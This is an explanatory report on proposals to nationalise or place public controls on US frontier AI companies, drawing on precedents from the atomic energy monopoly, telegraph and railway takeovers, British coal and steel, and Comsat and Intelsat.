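# Public ownership and national control of advanced AI: arguments, precedents and what a popular vote could settle

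## What would it mean to nationalise AI, and how did it become a political question?

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or industry into state ownership, with or without compensation. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, banks and oil fields. Since 2024, researchers, officials and legislators in the United States have discussed nationalising the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Most plans would leave these companies in private hands but give a public body some power over what they do or some share of what they earn. "Public control" is a wider term for any power of a public body to decide what a company does, whether or not the public owns it.

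*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the usual reasons people want public control of AI as safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing. Whether a given plan would serve any of these aims depends on what the state would acquire.

### What there is to own

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models. Each model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training. Unlike anything in a coal mine, the weights can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The company also has staff who know how to train the next model, the data they train it on, chips and data centres (together called "compute"), and many contracts with suppliers and customers.

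An AI company often does not own the compute it uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported these figures from the company's prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through the same cloud companies' marketplaces, which accounted for about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

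A government that took every share in Anthropic would get the model weights, the contracts and the bills. The company would still rent its machines from Google and Amazon, and its staff could resign. Google, by contrast, designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of a company that also runs a search engine, an advertising business and a phone operating system. A state that wanted only the AI would have to separate the laboratory from the rest of the company.

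### Who owns the leading companies

Most of the leading American AI developers now trade on a stock exchange. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have done so for years. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, soon after merging with his AI company xAI (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4%.

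OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the large exception. It ruled out a listing in 2026 and now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). When the company reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*. Later share sales may have changed that split.

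A stock market listing makes one kind of public ownership easy, because a government could buy an AI company's shares at the market price, as a pension fund does. What the government would gain from owning them is a separate question.

### Three rights that ownership bundles together

Lawyers and economists often treat ownership as a bundle of rights, and three of them matter here: the right to income, the right to decide, and the right to exclude others. The owner of a house usually holds all three, and so can collect rent from it, decide what happens in it, and lock the door. At the leading AI companies, different people already hold these rights.

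Anthropic is the clearest case. Amazon and Google hold a class of stock that carries a full claim on profits but no vote on general matters. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share of another class, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9%. The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose existing trustees choose new ones, elects the other four. Zinner describes these arrangements from the prospectus. They mean that a government that tried to nationalise the company by buying every ordinary share on the market would still lose any general vote on which the founders opposed it, so it would need either their consent or a law.

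OpenAI divides the rights differently. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company's stock, but it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. Microsoft owns slightly more stock but appoints no directors.

The right to exclude is less familiar in company law but may matter most for AI. Whoever holds it can refuse to release a model, choose who may use it, and keep the weights from being copied. Anthropic used this right in 2026 when it gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The US government then used part of this right without owning any shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, after officials came to believe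 that users could bypass its safeguards.

Different reasons for public control require different rights. Sharing the wealth requires only a right to income, which a non-voting stake like Amazon's would provide. Safety requires the right to decide what a company trains and when it releases the result. Security against foreign spies or criminals mostly requires the right to keep people out. A plan that achieves one of these goals may do nothing for the others, and people arguing about "owning AI" often conflate them.

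### A scale of public control

Governments have used many arrangements between leaving an industry alone and taking it over. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What the public body can do | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Set rules and punish breaches | The US Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines |
| Government purchasing | Set terms as a large customer | The US Navy's orders from private shipyards |
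| Golden share | Veto named decisions without owning the company | The US government's special share in US Steel, from 2025 |
| Minority stake | Collect part of the income, with few votes or none | The US government's stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel, from 2025 |
| Voting half-stake | Collect about half the income and block or carry shareholder votes | Austria's 51% of the electricity company Verbund |
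| Utility regulation | Fix prices and oblige a private company to serve everyone | State commissions' control of US electricity companies |
| Temporary seizure | Run the company for a time while the owners keep their title | The US government's operation of the railways, 1917 to 1920 |
| Full ownership | Hold all the rights of an owner | Britain's coal mines from 1947 |
| Legal monopoly | Own the activity and forbid anyone else to carry it on | Production of fissile material under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |

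Only the last two rows are nationalisation in the strict sense. The order of the rest is debatable, because each form takes something different from the owners. Utility regulation transfers no shares, yet a commission that fixes a company's prices may constrain it more than a shareholder with half the votes. A golden share covering one crucial decision, such as the release of a model, could give the state more power than a tenth of the stock.

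Full ownership and legal monopoly differ more for AI than they did for coal. A government that bought Anthropic would own one of several developers, and the others could carry on unless it also banned private work of the same kind. Proposals for a centralised project, in which one state-led programme replaces several competing developers, therefore belong at the bottom of the table.

A public option, which is separate from the scale, is a publicly owned service that competes with private ones rather than replacing them. The city's electricity company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, for example, sells internet access in competition with private providers. A public AI service like this would take no rights from any existing company, but it would have to find its own chips, staff and money.

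China's government has extensive control over AI developers without having nationalised them. The leading developers are mostly private or partly private firms, but The Cairo Review lists the means Beijing already has to control them: party channels, security reviews, compulsory registration of models, state purchasing, and the allocation of compute. The article calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with these powers has little need to seize a laboratory, and some reason not to, since the best researchers might leave.

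### From forecast to bill

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay forecasting that the US government would bring the leading AI work into one state-led project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over military use of the company's models. By that June a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn had mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligent AI, and President Donald Trump had expressed interest in public stakes in the leading companies. An executive order that month let developers volunteer their models for government testing before release. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of a bill that would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a new public fund as a one-time tax (PYMNTS,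 *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). According to reports in early July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the government, which Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, compared with the stakes Washington had already taken in US Steel and Intel. On 30 October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

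Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, also expected more state control but proposed a different model from Aschenbrenner's, which it called "soft nationalization". In this model the government adds to its control piece by piece as security worries grow, and takes over outright only as a last resort. The group sorted the available powers into thirteen sets, each ranging from something close to ordinary regulation to something close to command. Oversight, for example, might begin with regular reports and end with officials stationed permanently inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at reactors. Influence over management might begin with an advisory seat and end with the government choosing directors and executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. A developer might first have to report a very large training run, later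 to ask permission for it, and in an extreme case to stop.

The group meant this as a prediction and did not recommend any of the steps. Its reasons were practical. The companies would be enormously expensive to buy, their AI work is hard to separate from their other businesses, and American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. If the government can meet its security needs with lesser powers, a takeover would add cost and lawsuits for little gain.

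The Cairo Review uses the phrase to describe a series of stages. First the state learns what the companies are doing, through reports and tests. Then it attaches conditions to training and release. After that it brings the companies into classified work and claims priority on their capacity. Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or in a crisis. The article names four developments that could move Washington through these stages: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It places the United States in mid-2026 at "state access without formal state control", since the June order created a 30-day route for early government access but did not require companies to obtain a licence.

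That is a fair description of the testing regime, but it fits the politics of ownership less well. On the staged model, ownership should come last, after weaker tools have failed. Yet by July 2026 a president, a senator and reportedly one of the companies had all raised the possibility of public shareholdings, while pre-release testing was still voluntary. This is probably because the two movements have different motives. Worry about security leads towards the rights to decide and exclude, while the wish to share the gains leads towards the right to income, which a government can acquire without first going through the earlier stages. Calling a reporting rule soft nationalisation also makes it unclear whether "nationalisation" means that property has changed hands.

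None of these events put the question to voters. Four common ways to do so differ in who answers and what effect the answer has. A poll asks a sample of people, often a thousand or so, and the result is not binding. A referendum asks the whole electorate, and the result may be binding or only advisory. A citizens' initiative is a proposal that reaches the ballot because enough voters signed it, so a government or parliament does not have to choose the subject. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations, which the authorities may accept or ignore. Some countries also set a quorum for referendums, which means the vote counts only if turnout, or the share of the electorate voting in favour, reaches a minimum.

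## What does the US state monopoly on atomic energy show?

The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's model for a state-led AI effort, was the secret wartime programme in which the US Army built the atomic bomb. It began in 1942 and cost about $2 billion. People who discuss nationalising AI often cite it, but they tend to conflate it with the peacetime monopoly on atomic energy, which Congress created a year after the war ended. Congress loosened that monopoly in 1954 and 1964, and broke up the agency in charge of it in 1974.

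The bomb needed materials that are very scarce in nature. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor. The Army therefore built huge separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, while scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The government owned these sites, but companies and universities ran them under contract, including the chemical company DuPont, which built and operated Hanford.

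### The fight over military control

Officials began drafting a peacetime law before the public knew the bomb existed. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up a committee to advise President Harry Truman on the weapon. Its members were already working on legislation that would keep the military in charge of atomic research, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On 3 October Truman urged Congress to pass the resulting May-Johnson bill. It would have given a new commission sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents. In some circumstances, military officers could have filled the commission's most powerful posts.

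Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings on the bill. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, testified for it, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history by F. G. Gosling, they argued that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Some of the most eminent physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, thought the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not.

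The dissenters went to Washington, lobbied members of Congress and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, supported them. According to the American Physical Society (APS), the scientists argued that civilians should control atomic energy and that secrecy rules would damage science. A petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge also argued that the commission could use its own security rules to hide decisions that people might want to criticise.

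The campaign worked. May held a second day of hearings, Truman withdrew his support, and a Senate committee spent most of November and December studying the physics with scientists' help. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a substitute bill that put a civilian commission in charge. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

Early in the scientists' campaign, TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some of them were convinced that "nationalization of atomic research would be a fatal error". Yet the McMahon bill also put the plants and the fissile material under state ownership. The scientists changed who would run the state monopoly that Congress kept. Civilian control was still incomplete. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, reports that from the Eisenhower administration onward the military obtained custody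 of nearly every American nuclear weapon, though it still needed presidential authority to use one.

### What Congress reserved to the state

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members, and the Senate confirmed them. The federal government's rights under the act varied by subject.

| Subject | What the government reserved | What private parties could still do |
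|---|---|---|
| Fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) | All title, including title to anything produced later | Hold it with permission for research, medicine or licensed uses, in amounts too small for a bomb |
| Production plants | Exclusive ownership | Own research facilities too small to supply a bomb within a reasonable time |
| Uranium and thorium ore | Deposits on public land, and a power to buy or take other supplies | Mine and own ore, but transfer it only under licence |
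| Weapons | Control of all manufacture and possession | Carry out research |
| Patents | A ban on patents for inventions useful only in weapons or in making fissile material | Patent other nuclear inventions, subject to compulsory licensing for a royalty |
| Information | "Restricted data" on weapons, fissile production and nuclear power | Publish whatever the Commission judged safe |

The information clause was the broadest. It covered all data in those fields, whoever had produced it, until the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Passing such data on with intent to help a foreign country could bring 20 years in prison, and a jury could recommend death if the intent was to injure the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate people before they could have access. These provisions were severe, even though the National WWII Museum counts looser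 limits on sharing knowledge among the scientists' gains.

Private companies kept a large role. Congress allowed the Commission to pay them to make fissile material in government-owned plants if they accepted frequent inspection, followed its security rules and did not subcontract without permission. In its annual report for 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) still listed its main sites as "AEC-owned, contractor-operated". It was then dividing the work at Hanford among several contractors, and had chosen the Battelle Memorial Institute to run the laboratories there. Battelle could also use government facilities for some private work. A state monopoly on AI could likewise let today's engineers stay with their current employers, if those employers agreed to the government's terms.

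The Act bound only people under American jurisdiction. Bush and Conant expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, and thought that after that only an international agreement could give security. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed an international authority that would own the facilities and materials needed for atomic weapons anywhere in the world. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, took the plan to the United Nations in June and added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. That December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from going further,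 according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### How the monopoly loosened

Congress had expected to revise the 1946 law, because nobody yet knew what civilian uses atomic energy would have. It replaced the law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which made commercial nuclear power possible by letting electricity companies own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them.

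The new law also required the Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* explains. The two duties soon conflicted. The Commission could grant a full commercial licence only after finding that a type of reactor had "practical value". After ten years it had made no such finding, so it licensed every power reactor as a research facility instead. A finding would in effect have ended direct federal aid for new reactors of that type. In May 1964 the coal industry's associations and the miners' union petitioned the Commission to declare ordinary water-cooled reactors practical, presumably to end their rival's subsidy.

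That August President Lyndon Johnson signed a law ending compulsory government ownership of fissile material. The law allowed private ownership at once and required it for power reactor fuel after June 1973. The government kept the enrichment plants, but from 1969 customers could bring their own uranium and pay to have it enriched. The Commission had proposed the change, and industry representatives supported it. One attraction was that the government would avoid having $3 billion or $4 billion tied up in reactor fuel by 1980. It probably also helped that fissile material was no longer scarce. Johnson had already ordered production cuts, and four of the Commission's 14 plutonium reactors were closing.

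The government gave up title to the fuel but kept another part of the bundle of rights, the right to exclude. Anyone who wanted to hold fissile material still needed a licence, and exports required an agreement with the foreign government. Much of the security provided by the 1946 monopoly could apparently survive without state ownership, at least once a licensing system and inspectors were in place.

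During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the Commission's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental protection. They saw a conflict of interest in an agency that promoted the industry it policed. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. On 11 October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed the law that separated them, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the research programmes and the national laboratories, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

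The conflict of interest was only part of the reason for the split. A US Senate committee's report on the bill listed two aims, one of which was to bring together the government's scattered energy research. A government that owned a leading AI developer would face a similar conflict, because it would be judging the safety of a product in which it had invested its own money and prestige. It could give that job to a separate body from the start, although the 1974 regulator covered only civilian activities, not the state's own weapons work.

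### What the public could know and decide

Americans voted in the presidential election of November 1944 without knowing that the Manhattan Project existed. Public argument began only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, and the monopoly became law less than a year later.

During that year, scientists with no political experience, backed by women's clubs and trade unions, turned a president against a bill he had endorsed. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, who supported longer hearings, said that "the American people must know more before their representatives act." But Congress made the decision without a public vote. The United States has no national referendum, and the next congressional elections came three months after Truman signed the Act. Voters in several countries and some American states did get a direct say on nuclear technology from the 1970s, but the question was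 about power stations.

The campaign decided whether control would be civilian or military, which people could judge without secret information. It was much harder for them to judge how many bombs or how much plutonium the country needed. Under the Act, the president set the amount of fissile material to be produced each year. The Commission had to keep a joint committee of 18 members of Congress "fully and currently informed", but everyone else depended on what the Commission chose to release. The petitioners' complaint about May-Johnson therefore also applied to the law that replaced it.

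Civilian matters later became more open. Congress held public hearings in 1963 and 1964 on private ownership of nuclear fuel, and the Commission received more than 100 comments when it asked whether reactors had practical value.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who compare AI to nuclear technology usually start with hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes institutions modelled on nuclear ones, including an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty limiting who can import advanced chips. He bases his case on the physical scale of AI training and the small number of suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear good under export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

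Electricity demand is similar too. The government's three uranium enrichment sites drew 5,250 megawatts in the 1964 financial year, and Belfield estimates that the data centre for a leading training run in 2030 could need about 5,000. A government can find and count enrichment plants and data centres of that size.

But the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve, whereas physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. A limit on chips that stops a dangerous training run one year may not stop an equivalent run a few years later. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers could spread training across many sites. Chips also have many uses besides training the most capable models, so a state that claimed all of them, as Congress claimed all plutonium, would take over much of ordinary computing.

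Model weights fit the 1946 scheme worse than chips do. The Commission could lend out plutonium in amounts too small for a weapon and recall it from anyone who broke the rules. It could not lend weights this way, because a borrower needs the complete file to run the model and could keep a copy after returning it. In this respect, weights are closer to restricted data than to fissile material. The record of protecting such data is discouraging. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite wartime secrecy, and the US government learned the extent of the spying only gradually after 1946, from decrypted cables.

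Atomic energy, unlike AI, also began under government ownership. Most of what the Atomic Energy Commission received in January 1947 was already government property. The Act instructed the president to transfer the Army's plants, weapons, technical records and contracts to the Commission. Where Congress did take private property, chiefly patents and small amounts of material, it promised just compensation. The Commission set the sum, and an owner who thought it too low could take half and sue for the rest. Nobody had to value a working industry, whereas a state monopoly on AI would have to take one from its shareholders. Opponents of nationalisation have the stronger argument here, because the Manhattan Project is a precedent for a state building something new and keeping it, and offers little guidance on taking over what private companies have already built.

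The 1946 Act also disturbed few customers. Fissile material's only large use was in weapons, and its only large buyer was the government, so Congress could move slowly on civilian uses. Before licensing any of them, the Commission had to report to Congress on its likely social, economic and international effects and then wait through 90 days of session. The same rule for AI would mean either withdrawing services that businesses and households already use or exempting them, and with them most of the industry. A narrower monopoly, covering only models above some level of danger, would be closer to the 1946 Act. It would require a test for danger as clear as the one for enriched uranium, but a model's abilities are much harder to measure than uranium's composition.

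*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes the comparison on political grounds, arguing that every dual-use technology that changes the balance of state power ends up under government authority, and that AI was following the same path when the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. But the paper's account of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, weakens the case for a monopoly. A government that holds a copy of the weights can run the model on its own terms, whatever the developer later decides, without taking it from anyone else.

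Grogan overstates how good these models are when he describes them as level with the best. In late 2026 they were some months behind, though that lag is short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests. A government could use advanced AI without a monopoly, so the main reason left for having one would be to keep the technology from everyone else. An American law could do that only for models that no one had yet published or stolen, and only until a foreign developer caught up.

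## What happened when governments took over telegraphs, railways and other industries?

Unlike the wartime atomic plants, most telegraphs, railways, mines and steelworks were privately owned before governments took them over. The table compares seven such takeovers.

| Takeover | Stated reason | Who decided | What the owners received | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraphs, 1870 | Cheaper telegrams and more offices | Parliament | Twenty years' profits | Privatisation in 1984, as part of British Telecom |
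| US railways, 1917 | Wartime congestion | The president, under a 1916 law | A yearly rent based on past income | Return to the owners after 26 months |
| US telephones and telegraphs, 1918 | Secure wartime communications | Congress and the president | Negotiated yearly payments | Return to the owners after a year |
| British coal, 1947 | Modernisation | Parliament, after an election pledge | About £165 million for the mines | Privatisation in 1994 |
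| British steel, 1951 | Public control of a basic industry | Parliament, after an election pledge | Stock market value | Sale of nearly all the companies, 1953 to 1963 |
| British steel, 1967 | Mergers and modernisation | Parliament, after an election pledge | Stock market value | Privatisation in 1988 |
| British Steel, 2026 | Keeping the last blast furnaces open | A minister, under a new law | Undecided | Still in public ownership |

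### Britain buys the telegraphs

In the 1860s private companies ran Britain's telegraphs. Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, argued that they served the public badly. Many telegraph offices were at railway stations outside town, and some towns had no office while others had rival offices side by side. Newspapers supported him because the companies had combined to sell them a single news service. The companies offered to merge, let Parliament cap their prices, and cut charges if they raised dividends by much, under rules similar to those for some gas and water companies. But both main parties had committed to buying the telegraphs before anyone had examined Scudamore's case closely, according to Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907).

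Meyer was an American economist who opposed public ownership, though he took much of his evidence from parliamentary papers. He gave his figures in dollars, which the table converts at five to the pound.

| Item | Official estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Buying out the telegraph and railway companies | £3 million to £4 million including extensions, later £6 million at most | About £8 million |
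| Railway companies' rights (part of the total above) | £0.7 million | £2 million to £2.2 million |
| Completing the network | £0.2 million, later £0.3 million | £1.7 million |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 51% to 56% | Over 92.5% on average |

The government first offered the companies the roughly £2.3 million they had invested, plus allowances for future growth and for the compulsory sale. They refused, and eventually accepted twenty times their latest annual profits. Those profits were growing by about 10% a year, so Scudamore told MPs that a year's delay would add £500,000 to the price.

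The government also discovered late that most of the lines stood on railway land. The railways could claim the business when the telegraph companies' leases ran out, so they too wanted payment. George Goschen, a banker and MP, warned that this might increase the bill by half. When an MP asked for a valuation in March 1869, a minister replied that none was possible until the arbitrations had finished. He added that the Treasury had never estimated the cost of building a separate network, according to *Electric telegraphs question* in Hansard, the official record of debates.

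Even Meyer wasn't sure the price was too high. The government had bought a working business with trained staff, and Parliament gave it a legal monopoly that later covered telephones and wireless. Traffic grew from about 6.5 million messages in 1868 to 92 million in 1902–03.

The finances were weaker. The telegraphs did not cover their costs, including interest, until around 1880, and MPs then cut the charge for a telegram almost in half against the government's wishes. Staff also had influence over MPs. During the 1906 election campaign, nearly 450 of the 670 candidates who won seats promised postal and telegraph workers a parliamentary inquiry into their pay. Meyer treated all this as mismanagement, but the campaigners for nationalisation had asked for cheaper telegrams, and Parliament had never settled whether the service should pay for itself.

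### American wartime control

By December 1917 the war had jammed American railways. Loaded freight cars queued outside the eastern ports, and government agencies had marked so much freight as urgent that the label meant little. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December, using a power Congress had given him the year before. The companies still owned the railways, and in March 1918 Congress promised them a yearly rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. It also set a deadline for returning control to them after the war.

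William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, ran the railways through experienced railway managers. He pooled freight cars, sent goods by the most direct line regardless of which company owned it, and held back shipments that a port could not yet unload. The companies could have done some of this themselves, but federal law restricted the pooling of traffic between competitors. The congestion cleared during 1918.

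McAdoo also raised wages, and that summer he raised freight rates by about a quarter. His successor kept rates roughly level in 1919 while costs continued to rise. Federal control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion. The government returned the railways to their owners in March 1920, and within six months the federal regulator let them raise freight rates by 25% to 40%. Part of that increase paid for a new wage award, but its size suggests that much of the government's loss came from holding rates down.

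The railway unions wanted public ownership to continue. In 1919 their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the railways with bonds and lease them to a new corporation. The public, the managers and the other employees would each have a third of the seats on its board, and the workforce and the government would share any surplus. A large and well-organised workforce supported the Plumb Plan, but opponents compared it to Bolshevism. Congress instead returned the railways to their owners and gave the regulator more power over them.

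The government controlled telephones and telegraphs for a shorter time. Congress authorised the takeover in July 1918, when telegraph operators were threatening to strike. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had long wanted the Post Office to run the networks, and he took charge on 1 August. He left the companies' managers in place and agreed to pay AT&T, the dominant telephone company, enough to cover its interest and usual dividends.

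Burleson then introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone and raised long-distance rates. The Supreme Court ruled that the states could not stop him. In April 1919 thousands of telephone operators in New England went on strike and won a pay rise within a week. Congress returned the companies to their owners at the end of July and let the higher rates continue for up to four months. Federal control had given the companies price rises that state regulators might have refused.

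### British coal and steel after 1945

The Labour Party won the 1945 general election on a manifesto that promised to nationalise coal, steel and several other industries. In March 1945, a committee of mining engineers had reported that Britain's mines were poorly equipped and that the large number of separate companies made them hard to modernise. The engineers proposed merging the companies, but ministers used their findings to argue for nationalisation.

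Britain's National Coal Board took over more than 900 mines and about 700,000 workers on 1 January 1947. A tribunal had set the total price for the mines, but dividing it among the companies took years. During the post-war shortage, the Board charged industry and households less for coal than it could have. Many of its customers then switched to oil and gas, and governments of both parties closed mines. Coal also declined in West Germany and Belgium, where private companies owned most of the mines, so the Board's shrinking output is weak evidence against state ownership.

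Steel changed hands more often because the parties disagreed about it. The House of Lords made Labour wait until after the 1950 general election to take over the companies, and Labour won that election by only five seats. A state corporation acquired the shares in February 1951, and the Conservatives returned to power that October. They sold nearly all the companies over the next ten years. Labour nationalised the largest producers again in 1967 and merged them into the British Steel Corporation. In the 1980s the corporation cut its workforce by about two-thirds and returned to profit, and the Conservatives sold it in 1988.

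Today's British Steel inherited the Scunthorpe works in Lincolnshire from that company. Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, bought British Steel out of liquidation in 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). Jingye promised to invest £1.2 billion. By March 2025 it was reporting losses of £700,000 a day. It refused a government offer of £500 million towards cleaner furnaces and announced plans to close Scunthorpe's two blast furnaces, the last in the country.

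The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) reports that on 28 March officials told ministers there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and recommended helping the local area instead. Three days later they learned that supplies of raw materials were at risk. Running out could let the blast furnaces cool, and a cooled furnace is costly and difficult to restart. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and in one day passed a law letting the business secretary give the company orders. Jingye still owned all the shares, but the government barred its representatives from the site.

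By the end of January 2026 the government had spent £377 million on the intervention. The furnaces had stayed lit, but production had missed its target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old. A government unit had estimated that closure could cost the local economy up to £802 million over five years and eliminate up to 10,000 jobs.

The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July 2026, and the business secretary used it within a day to take British Steel into public ownership. Ministers said they could not agree on a sale that gave taxpayers acceptable value, according to the UK Government's *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*. Ministers had not yet laid the regulations before Parliament when the transfer took effect, and a minister apologised for this.

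The same minister told MPs that an independent valuer would decide the compensation and that it "could be nil", according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). In March, *Labour offer Chinese group multi-million pound compensation deal in British Steel dispute* (Sledge, 2026) had reported a government offer of less than £100 million. Jingye complained in a statement carried by AAP that the government had refused reasonable compensation because the company had "no value". By June, Jingye had already begun consultations under an investment treaty. The two sides may be measuring different things, since a company that loses money every day can be worth nothing to a buyer even if its closure would cost the country a great deal.

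In September 2026 British Steel was still costing taxpayers £1.3 million a day. The government could not tell MPs what the final cost would be or how the company would become profitable, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). Eastern Eye's *UK Government to Acquire Speciality Steel UK* (2026) reported that the government announced plans that month to acquire a second steelmaker after a private deal fell through.

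### Comsat and Intelsat

The US government took a different approach to communications satellites. In 1962 the industry barely existed, so there was little to take over. Some senators wanted the government to own the satellites because taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research, and because they feared that AT&T would otherwise control the business. They filibustered a bill for private ownership until the Senate voted to end debate for the first time since 1927.

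Congress then created Comsat, a private company with a federal charter. It sold its first shares in 1964, half to communications companies and half to the public. The president appointed three of its 15 directors, but the government owned none of the stock.

Comsat also represented the United States in Intelsat, an international organisation that the US and its allies founded in August 1964 to own satellites together. Comsat began with 61% of the investment and managed the system. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share of the required investment and of the income rose with its use of the satellites. Votes on the board followed these shares, although no member could cast more than 40%.

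Comsat's share fell as other countries' traffic grew. From the 1980s, private satellites and fibre-optic cables competed for Intelsat's customers, and its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

Because both organisations were founded as new bodies, neither faced a dispute over compensation. An "Intelsat for AI" could avoid such a dispute only if it built its own models or if companies joined willingly. If ownership were based on use, the United States would probably also have the largest share at first, as it did in 1964, so allies would need some limit on US votes.

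### Do state-owned companies perform worse?

In *From State to Market* (2001), the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter surveyed research on privatisation and concluded that private companies were more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Some of the studies compared state-owned and private companies in the same industry, while others followed companies before and after their sale. An influential 1994 study of the second kind, by Megginson and two colleagues, covered 61 companies in 18 countries for the three years before privatisation and the three years after. On average, profits, output per worker and investment rose, debt fell, and employment did not shrink.

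Selection could explain some of that difference. Governments choose which companies to sell and may sell the most promising first. They may also carry out painful restructuring before the sale, as Britain did with steel in the 1980s. Governments also often take over companies that no private buyer wants, as with British Steel in 2026. These practices make public ownership look worse than it is. Profit is also a poor measure of a service when its owner has ordered low prices, as Parliament did for the telegraphs.

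Competition may matter as much as ownership. In 1980 Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen compared Canada's two national railways, one public and one private, which competed for the same traffic. The public railway started out less productive but had caught up by the 1970s. Privatisation often introduces competition too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. David Newbery and Michael Pollitt estimated in 1997 that costs fell by about 5% when Britain broke up and sold the state electricity generator for England and Wales. They also found that the new shareholders gained while customers and the government lost.

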